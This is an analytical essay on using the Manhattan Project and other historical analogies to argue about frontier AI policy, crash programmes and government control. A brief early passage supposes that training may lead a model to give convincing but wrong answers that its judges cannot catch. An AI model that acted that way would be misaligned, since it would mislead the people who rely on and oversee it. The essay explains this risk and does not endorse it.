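# Historical analogies for frontier AI: the Manhattan Project, alchemy and industrial chemistry

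## How an argument from a historical analogy works

Three historical comparisons recur in arguments about the most powerful AI systems and their dangers. The first is with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. The second is with alchemy, the long practice of working on metals and elixirs that preceded chemistry. The third is with the chemical industry, including its poisonous products and plant explosions. Some people who make these comparisons want a crash programme run by the state, some want an international agency or stricter safety rules, and some want a halt to the research.

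Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a chess program or a spam filter, one of these models can draft a contract, write software or work through a long task on a computer. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, which may come next and would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

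A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on vast amounts of text. At each step the network predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. In later rounds developers reward answers that people prefer or that solve a set task. In ordinary software, a programmer specifies what the machine should do in each case, and when something goes wrong a colleague can usually find the faulty line. Nobody writes a frontier model's behaviour line by line, and its developers can only partly explain why the trained parameters work. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

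The alignment problem is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It arises because training favours whatever scores well on the cases developers thought to include, and quite different dispositions may score equally well on those cases. If people reward a model for answers they approve of, the model may learn to give correct answers or merely convincing ones. These two dispositions lead to different answers only when the judges cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, which is also when mistakes are hardest to catch.

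### Likenesses, differences and causes

An argument from a historical analogy compares a source case (the historical episode) with a target case (the thing the speaker wants to understand). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy, in which the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used this form of argument in 1785 when he suggested that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

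John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such a comparison in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed the theory in 1966. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that the target may or may not share. Every conclusion from analogy comes from this neutral part. Reid's did, because he knew that the Earth had life but did not know whether Mars did.

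The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed that counting likenesses and subtracting differences does not measure the strength of an argument from analogy. For example, "has the same colour as" obeys the same formal rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody infers from this that congruent line segments do too.

Hesse's remedy was to require a causal link, in the source case, between the known likenesses and the feature that the speaker wants to carry over to the target. Reid's argument looks weak by this standard, because he gave no reason to think that having a moon helps to produce life. Hesse also ruled out any analogy in which the target lacks something essential to how the source works. For instance, physicists had modelled heat as a flowing fluid, but in Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable once they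 found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

Both conditions are probably too strict for science in general. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction of electricity to metal points, but he still had good grounds for predicting that pointed rods would attract lightning. It is also impossible to say which differences are essential without knowing what conclusion the analogy is meant to support. The causal condition fits historical episodes better, since a "lesson of history" is nearly always a claim that one thing led to another.

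The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. An atom is not hot or yellow like the sun, but in the old textbook picture its electrons orbit the nucleus roughly as planets orbit the sun. By the same reasoning, the fact that a bomb and a computer program have almost nothing in common as objects is no objection to the Manhattan Project comparison.

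An analogy can mislead even when its relations match. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for early Mars, despite the weaker resemblance.

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who also wrote the Stanford entry, concluded that one should start with the explanation of the source case and treat overall resemblance as secondary. Bartha sets two conditions. There must be a clear connection in the source between the similarities and the inferred feature, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy to prevent it. A disanalogy is a difference that weakens the conclusion. For example, the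 square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha's method tests this guess by listing what the proof about rectangles relies on and checking whether any of it is known to be missing in three dimensions. Differences that don't affect anything the proof relies on don't matter. For a historical episode, a causal account has to take the place of the proof, and listing many differences does little to weaken the analogy unless at least one of them undermines a step in that account.

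### Neustadt and May's procedure

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a Harvard course for legislators, ambassadors and military officers, and published its method in 1986 as *Thinking in Time*. In their method, the decision-maker begins by listing what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed about the present situation, before anyone mentions a precedent.

A 1986 review of the book in The New York Review of Books describes what can happen without such a list. In 1979 American officials discovered a Soviet "brigade" in Cuba, presumed it had just arrived, and let a political crisis develop. Nobody had asked when the troops came. They had almost certainly been there since 1962, but by the time this emerged, the affair had badly damaged Senate support for an arms treaty.

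The analogies come only after that, each with its likenesses and differences written out. Quartz's *Could World War III be coming?* describes how May had students write the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draw a line down the middle, and list at least three similarities in one column and three differences in the other. Neustadt and May thought the exercise might have helped Harry Truman in 1950, when he saw North Korea's invasion of the South as a repeat of the aggression of the 1930s. Even if the parallel was sound, it supported driving the invaders out, which the League of Nations had failed to do in the earlier cases. It did not support going on to conquer North Korea, which brought China into the war.

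*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes two other steps, which test the presumptions. One is to put odds on expected outcomes, and the other is to ask "Alexander's Question", which is what new evidence would change a current presumption. An outline from NASA's history office also advises asking "What is the story?" instead of "What is the problem?"

The evidence that this method improves decisions is mostly anecdotal. The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy's advisers took seriously the analogy between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, and dropped weaker analogies such as Suez. But the crisis happened more than twenty years before the method existed, and Donato concedes that it would be simplistic to credit history with defusing it. Another weakness is that all six entries on the two-column page may be irrelevant to the conclusion,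 a problem that Bartha's conditions help to address.

### Describing, predicting, recommending, warning

People use analogies in at least four ways, and each needs a different amount of support. A descriptive analogy, such as the comparison of the atom to a solar system, helps a beginner picture the subject and need not prove anything. People also use analogies to predict that an outcome of the source case will recur in the target case, to recommend a measure because it worked before, or to warn that the target case could go wrong in the same way.

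The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which a conclusion can be plausible. It may have some degree of probability, or it may only deserve to be taken seriously and investigated. A prediction must be plausible in the first sense. The second is often enough for a warning, particularly when the harm would be large and investigating it takes little effort. A recommendation needs the most support, because the conditions that made the measure work in the past must be present again and the measure must also be better than the alternatives.

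This is why a difference between two cases can invalidate a recommendation without invalidating a warning. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a useful analogy for the American war. Bundy saw almost no similarities. France had fought to keep a colony, while the United States was backing an independent nation. France had half a million troops in a major war and an unstable government, whereas the American commitment was small and Johnson had just won election by a huge margin.

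Suppose someone had recommended that the United States do as France did and negotiate a withdrawal. Bundy's point about the colony would have weakened that proposal, since France could end its war by giving up a possession, while the United States would have been abandoning an ally. But Vice-President Hubert Humphrey had warned Johnson that February that political opposition at home would steadily mount as the fighting deepened. His warning depends on a long war and many deaths eroding public support, which they do whether the army is defending a colony or an ally. The other differences, the small commitment and the popular president, were real in 1965 but belonged to an early stage of the war.

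A warning drawn from history fails if the two cases differ in a way that removes the mechanism that caused the harm. Even a sound warning does not establish how likely the harm is or what to do about it. Because the bar for a warning is low, contradictory warnings can also meet it. In the debate over Vietnam, according to an essay from the Rockefeller Foundation, one camp called it "more like Munich", where concessions had encouraged Hitler, and the other called it "more like Korea", a quagmire.

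### Convenient precedents and single cases

Anyone who knows a little history can find a precedent for a policy already chosen. According to Farnam Street's summary, May complained that policymakers seize on the first analogy that comes to mind without looking for others or testing whether it fits. The problem is worse because people tend to remember cases that are similar on the surface. In a study Gentner describes, people had to argue for a course of action by analogy with films they had seen. Seventy per cent retrieved and used a film that resembled the situation on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched. Experts do better in their own field, but few people are experts in both AI and the history they cite.

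The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* catalogues 55 analogies for AI. Even after choosing a historical episode, one must choose which point in it to compare. Bundy compared America in 1965 with France in 1954, on the verge of defeat. France in 1950 or 1951, before the heavy commitment and casualties, would have been a closer and much less comfortable match. People also draw opposite lessons from the same events. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* (2016) notes that some take Vietnam to show the limits of American power, while others point to the atrocities that followed the defeat as a reason to use that power more assertively.

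A single case is also poor evidence for a general claim. One of Aristotle's examples has this problem. It goes from one war between neighbours that turned out badly, Thebes against Phocis, to the general claim that fighting neighbours is an evil, and then to the conclusion that Athens should not fight Thebes. Similarly, if a government spends heavily, keeps its work secret and succeeds, historians cannot tell from the success alone whether it was due to the money, the secrecy or luck. They can narrow the possibilities by tracing from documents who decided what and when. Beyond that they need other cases, including ones where the supposed cause was present and the result was different.

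Some historians would abandon historical analogies altogether. An essay from the American Historical Association calls analogies in policy debate "facile and untrustworthy". The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that officials facing something new will use them anyway, and recommends comparing two to four episodes and treating a similarity as the start of an inquiry. That seems the better advice for AI, because the public will hear these comparisons whatever historians think of them.

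### "AI is the new electricity"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity" in 2017, concluding that AI would transform nearly every industry, as electricity had about a century earlier. A language model doesn't look much like a power station or a cable, so the argument has to rest on shared relations, such as the relation between a technology and the industries that use it.

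| In electrification | In AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of supply ran lamps, motors and heaters | One model writes, translates and programs | Well |
| Large power stations served many customers | A few companies train models that many others use | Fairly well, though some developers publish models for anyone to run |
| Factories gained most after owners rebuilt them around small motors | Firms may gain most after they reorganise their work | Plausibly, but the pace may differ |
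| Engineers contained shocks and fires with insulation, fuses and wiring codes | Developers and regulators would contain harm with similar technical standards | Badly |

The first three rows contain a causal account. An input that is useful almost everywhere spreads almost everywhere, and the largest gains come only after people have reorganized their work around it. AI is, as the Rockefeller Foundation essay puts it, a general-purpose technology and not a distinct industry, so the account applies to it and the prediction of wide effects is a good one. A prediction about timing would be weaker, because electrification took decades partly because people had to string the wires, while AI reaches its users over existing networks.

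The most important difference is in the last row. Electric current follows laws that engineers know, so they can calculate the load on a circuit and fit a fuse that will break the circuit if it is overloaded. A frontier model's behaviour comes from training, its developers cannot fully specify or predict it, and a model working towards a goal may take steps that nobody anticipated. This difference barely weakens the prediction that AI will spread, but it undermines the recommendation that people sometimes attach to it, that society made electricity safe with ordinary product standards and can do the same with AI. The warning about relying on a single supplier also still holds, because a town that runs everything on one supplier stops when that supplier fails, whatever it sells.

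### Questions to ask of any comparison

1. What happened in the source case, and which parts of the story are known, unclear or merely presumed?
2. Is the speaker describing, predicting, recommending or warning?
3. What caused the outcome in the source case, and how good is the evidence for that cause?
4. Could the same cause operate in frontier AI, or does some difference block it?
5. Which other precedents, or other moments in the same episode, would an opponent choose?
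6. What new evidence should make the speaker give the comparison up?

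## The Manhattan Project as a model for a crash programme

The Manhattan Project has become the standard example of a crash programme, a well-funded, centrally directed effort to reach one technical goal quickly. In 1939 physicists were still studying nuclear fission on laboratory benches, and by the summer of 1945 the project had given the United States an industry that made atomic bombs. American officials now invoke the project when they want the country to move faster on AI.

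### An army construction project

Deborah Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the chronology and costs. From 1939, scientists who feared a German bomb urged the government to speed up atomic research. President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb programme in January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and gave final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run it, under General Leslie Groves. The project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1946.

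Most of the effort went into making the explosive material. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, but a uranium bomb needs the rare and slightly lighter uranium-235. The two are chemically almost identical, so engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to separate them by weight. One plant sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. Another pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont built reactors that turned uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Nobody could be sure in 1942 which method would produce enough material, so the army paid for several at once.

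Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. The simplest design, which drives two pieces of metal together, does not work with plutonium, so they had to squeeze a ball of it evenly from all sides with precisely shaped explosives.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, writes that the project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 people in June 1944, nearly one American in every thousand. The vast majority did not know what the work was for. Oak Ridge and Hanford received about 80 per cent of the money, and Los Alamos 4 per cent. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, concludes that the project was mostly engineering and practical chemistry, because physicists had worked out the essential theory of fission by the summer of 1942.

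According to Stine, the project cost $2.2 billion, against an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its most expensive year it took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP).

### What officials have asked for

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). AGI means AI that can match or outdo people at all kinds of mental work. In particular, the commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority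 in a system that makes manufacturers fill certain government orders before others.

The commission can only recommend, and as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* points out, it offered no specific funding plan. Its model also differs from the wartime one in that the money would go largely to companies that already lead the field, and the commissioners did not propose a government laboratory to build AGI.

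The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" in the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). That day the department issued a request for information asking developers how they might use 16 federal sites for data centres, with the aim of having some running by the end of 2027. In September the department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) invited companies to build and power data centres at Idaho National Laboratory, and officials expected the private sector to supply the funding. WPLN reported that Wright told an audience at Oak Ridge, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2", although the government was mainly offering land and quicker permits.

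On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order requires the energy secretary to build a platform that gives researchers access to federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computers, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that the Energy Department's stated aim is to double the productivity of research.

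The Genesis Mission therefore applies AI to fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and is not a programme to build AGI. The order also sets aside no money. *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (Zhang, 2025) calls it an unfunded mandate because it includes the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times. Congress can still fund the mission, but the order alone commits far less than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests.

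### The argument for a crash programme

The commission's proposal is the one that most needs the historical comparison, because it recommends a programme on the ground that a similar one worked. Its argument depends on four premises:

1. The goal is clear enough that people will know when they have reached it.
2. Scientists already understand the basic principles, so most of the remaining work is engineering.
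3. More money and better coordination would greatly speed up that work.
4. The government can direct the people and companies who do it.

All four were broadly true of the bomb by the end of 1942. If they are also true of AGI, a determined government could probably build it much sooner than companies working separately, though that doesn't mean it should.

### Knowing when the project has succeeded

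Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that building a bomb was a complicated but clearly defined problem. After the test in New Mexico, everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. AGI has no such test, and animal researchers cannot even agree on what counts as general intelligence in a crow or an ape.

The commission describes AGI as "as good as or better than" human capabilities in every cognitive domain, but then adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first half of this definition and fail the second. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* reports that on 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra and welcomed the audience to the era of AGI. If he was right, the commission's race is already over, yet OpenAI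 and its rivals are still building more capable models.

Vague goals can hold back a well-funded programme. Stine compared the Manhattan Project with federal research on energy technology after the oil crisis of 1973. Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent about $7 billion a year on this research (in 2008 dollars), compared with an average of $4 billion a year on the bomb. Over 35 years the total came to $118 billion, more than five times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but people have generally judged the results less successful. Stine points out that officials wanted clean, cheap and secure energy, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The results also had to sell on the open market, whereas the army was the only customer for the bomb.

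AI looks more like the energy programme in both respects. Developers want models to be capable, cheap, safe and profitable, and most of their customers are private. A government could make the project easier to manage by choosing a narrower goal, such as a system that finds flaws in military software, but it would then no longer be trying to build AGI.

### Is AGI one Manhattan Project away?

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when a crash programme could achieve AGI. They used the term "runway" for the period in which the main theoretical breakthroughs are complete and a huge engineering effort could finish the job within a few years. Before that, extra money does little. They argued that the United States could have put 40 per cent of its GDP into military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew how to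 divide the problem into tasks such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, so there was no sensible way to spend the money. Levin and Maas say that a problem people can divide in this way has a large "surface area".

Levin and Maas considered three possibilities for AGI. The field might not have reached the "runway", the stage at which a crash programme could speed up progress to AGI. It might already be on the runway, if developers could reach AGI by making existing models larger and training them on more data. Or there might be no runway, because the last step would be a single unexpected idea that more money could not speed up. In 2020 they thought the first was most likely, largely because no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although several technology companies could have afforded it. Governments had also made expensive mistakes about timing before.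 The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what Levin and Maas regard as a premature attempt at AGI.

The largest American cloud and AI companies have now committed hundreds of billions of dollars for 2026 alone, which suggests that a runway has appeared. Levin and Maas listed five other signs of one: a map of the remaining sub-problems, a known relation between resources and results, a greater role for capital relative to scientific talent, several parallel approaches, and quick feedback from experiments.

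Frontier AI offers good evidence for pursuing approaches in parallel. Developers can improve a model through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, or through later training with rewards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress came from the later stage. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. OpenAI could make progress with one approach while the other stalled, much as the army could have relied on Hanford if Oak Ridge had failed.

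How results depend on resources is only partly known. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, can be used to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. But he warns that it misses everything later training adds. Developers also cannot tell from a forecast of the loss which abilities will appear at a given level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, remarked about OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive where.

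Martin and Halina's strongest objection was that a crash programme would be a risky investment because nobody understood the principles of intelligence, whereas the Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. Nobody understands those principles in 2026 either, but developers have made models much more capable without that understanding, so the lack of it is no longer a good reason to think that a crash programme would fail.

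One worry about a crash programme for AI is that it could advance capability much faster than alignment. Money speeds up work most when researchers can measure the results quickly. A computer can often check the answer to a mathematics problem or test a piece of software, but alignment is much harder to check. A government could therefore reach the point where a crash programme would succeed at capability while still being far from that point for alignment. Levin and Maas also warned that the incentive to rush could compromise safety.

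### What more money would buy

A crash programme for AI would presumably buy an enormous number of chips and train a much larger model than anyone had before. Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that this would achieve less than one might expect. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that some took far fewer.

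By a rough estimate, a large AI training run costs far less than the Manhattan Project did. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion in today's money, more than 250 times as much.

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models similarly shows that the company gained more from better training after pretraining than from a bigger model. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.904 and 0.902, where lower is better), but on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. The larger GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137.

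Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concluded in remarks reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that much of the recent improvement has come from better algorithms, and that computing power is a poorer guide to progress than outsiders had assumed. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an outside nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

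Even if progress depends on ideas, a government with a very large budget could buy more research as well as larger training runs. METR's best guess was that much of the acceleration came from AI itself, which now helps with Anthropic's research and runs on chips that money can buy. McCandlish likewise still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research. It is unclear, though, how much faster the important ideas would come, and METR cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

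A single national project could also pool the methods of rival companies. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report because, as McCandlish explained in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), describing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap. Other companies presumably keep useful methods from their rivals too. Pooling these methods may be a stronger argument for a crash programme than the money.

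### One Manhattan Project every 19 days

La Nación puts the planned 2026 investment of the largest American cloud and AI companies at between $660 billion and $725 billion, more than 60 per cent above the previous year. At that rate, the companies would spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's $36 billion cost every 18 to 20 days.

The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the gap look larger than it was for the people paying. Prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, while the American economy, measured in dollars, has grown about 140-fold. If US GDP was about $230 billion in 1945 and is about $32 trillion in 2026, the comparison looks like this:

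| Measure | Manhattan Project | AI investment in 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's prices | $36 billion in total | $660–725 billion | 18 to 20 projects a year |
| Total cost as a share of one year's GDP | About 1% | 2.1–2.3% | A little over two projects a year |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 2.1–2.3% | Five to six times as much |

As a share of GDP, the companies spend the equivalent of one Manhattan Project every five or six months. Martin and Halina thought in 2019 that only a wealthy state could fund even one project on this scale, and probably only in wartime. Levin and Maas estimated that such a programme would need about $80 billion a year and would be effectively beyond the private sector. Companies now spend eight or nine times that amount.

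These ratios all compare different kinds of spending. The 2026 figure covers data centres that serve ordinary customers as well as research on frontier models, and it is spread across competing companies that duplicate much of one another's work. The companies also hope to earn their money back, whereas nobody expected the bomb to make a profit. The $36 billion figure does not fully reflect the demands of the wartime project, which took workers and metals that the rest of the war effort needed and a sizeable fraction of the country's electricity. The amount spent also doesn't show how close anyone is to AGI, as the energy programme illustrates.

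In 1942 no company would have spent 0.4 per cent of GDP on an atomic bomb, so the bomb needed a government programme. Companies are already spending far more than that on AI, which weakens one common reason for wanting a government programme now. Supporters would have to justify one by something companies cannot provide, such as better security, pooled knowledge or public control over what gets built.

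### Who would be in charge

Critics in 2026 say that frontier AI lacks the public control the Manhattan Project had. "Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer", a column in Mint in October, calls the two undertakings polar opposites. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory for the government, while Altman runs a private company, OpenAI. The column points out that the government started the bomb project, oversaw it throughout, controlled the technology afterwards and understood the science. La Nación adds that a public agency supervising AI today would depend on information from the companies, because nobody outside them can evaluate their models properly.

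The historian Adam Tooze, also writing in autumn 2026, objects that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas those behind the bomb were scientists, soldiers and officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, people immediately suspect them of trying to protect their market position. Tooze traces this difference to a shift of research budgets from the public to the private sector after the Cold War. The Manhattan Project began an era of state-funded science, but Tooze thinks the administration that now invokes the project strongly opposes that system.

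Private companies were important in the 1940s too. DuPont built the Hanford reactors, and Tooze notes that during the later nuclear arms race, contractors worked hard to keep Washington alarmed so that their funding would continue. The difference from today is that the wartime government chose the goal and owned the results. Zhang points out that it seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents. Under the Genesis Mission, officials must instead negotiate with companies over who owns what, and Zhang concludes that the United States has gone from owner to tenant. This slightly overstates the change, since the mission also relies on the government's own laboratories, supercomputers and data, but it fairly describes the government's position at the frontier, where private companies own the leading models.

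Levin and Maas thought a crash programme would not require gathering scientists at a remote site. A government could secretly support private companies and leave the work spread across the country. In their view, only the funding and urgency would have to resemble those of the Manhattan Project. That could be enough to speed up the work, but it would not give the government the control that Groves had.

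The US government took more control over frontier AI in 2026. Lawfare described the change that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

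These events make it hard to maintain that AI and the bomb are polar opposites, because a government that can take a company's best products off the market has real power over it. But the Manhattan Project needed a government that could direct the work. Commerce Department officials did not decide how Anthropic trained those models or what they were for, and the models already existed when the department acted. Controls on release also do little about models that companies keep for their own use, some of which help to develop the next generation. Rules based on computing power can miss models too. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable ones, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

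### What came with wartime control

A government could try to close these gaps by taking charge of the whole enterprise, as the US government did in 1942. Wellerstein's account of that effort is discouraging. Roosevelt paid for the early work out of discretionary funds because Vannevar Bush, who organised wartime science, thought it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the request before a congressional committee. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. In December 1942 Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. It eventually cost about five times that, and secrecy hid the overrun.

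The secrecy also made it easier for the purpose to change. The project began as protection against a German bomb. As the investment grew, the people in charge came to assume they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy, and a small committee began to study the postwar consequences only in May 1945. Wellerstein concludes that only a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb could justify another project run this way.

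Martin and Halina reject the comparison on five counts but accept it on the question of who controls how the technology is used. The Manhattan Project built a device, but its scientists had little influence over its use, and Martin and Halina expect the same to happen with AI. This warning depends on a government pursuing a powerful technology in a hurry and telling few people what it is doing, not on a precise definition of AGI or how much computing power a model needs. By early November 2026, The Information reported, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models.

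## The wartime race and its secrets

Many supporters of a crash programme for AI want one because they believe a rival is close behind. The commission that in 2024 asked Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project saw China as that rival. Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one side will win. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used it in 2026 after the Beijing start-up Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3, which reached the top of a coding leaderboard within hours. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation.

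In the version of this argument that draws on the bomb, a dangerous rival is close, whoever finishes first will gain a decisive advantage, and secrecy can protect a lead. Going fast is therefore the safe choice, even if the technology is dangerous.

### Germany had already dropped out

The Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb. The chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 German officials had held a secret meeting on the subject and started a project in the war office. When Germany invaded Norway, it captured the world's main plant for heavy water, which one type of reactor needs.

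But Germany never attempted anything on the American scale. In 1942 its leaders concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they continued only modest reactor research. General Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project that September, and it received high priority. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts American spending at about $15 million before then and $1.8 billion afterwards. The United States therefore spent about 99 per cent of the money after Germany had stopped competing to build a bomb.

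The German scientists also made technical mistakes. Faulty measurements led them to rule out graphite for reactors, which left them dependent on the Norwegian heavy water. They arranged their uranium in layers for most of the war, and only in February 1945 tried the more efficient lattice that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of in 1939. The lattice brought them close to a self-sustaining chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

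Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the German programme when they put so much effort into sabotaging the heavy-water plant. An American intelligence mission called Alsos began looking for evidence in Italy and then followed the armies into France. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of making one soon. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer that the United States would now not have to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

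By then the army had built most of the factories, and 1944 alone accounted for about half the project's total cost. Officials had also found other reasons to continue. They hoped to end the war with Japan without an invasion and before the Soviet Union could claim a share in the occupation, and to strengthen their position against Moscow in Europe. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

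The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. These two mistakes are a good argument for spending money to find out how far along a rival is. They also suggest asking Neustadt and May's "Alexander's Question" at the start, so that officials decide in advance what they will do if the rival turns out to be far behind. They do not prove that the next race will be imaginary, and in 1941 it would have been reckless to assume that Germany would fail.

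### What the Soviet spies took

Groves kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan, which seem to have achieved little by spying. He failed to keep it from the Soviet Union, then an American ally. One Soviet official later estimated that his country's spies had supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages.

Soviet intelligence had networks abroad before the war and recruited communist sympathisers. It rarely offered physicists money, and found that appeals to the good of the world worked better. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Soviet officials had the British findings at about the same time as American scientists did.

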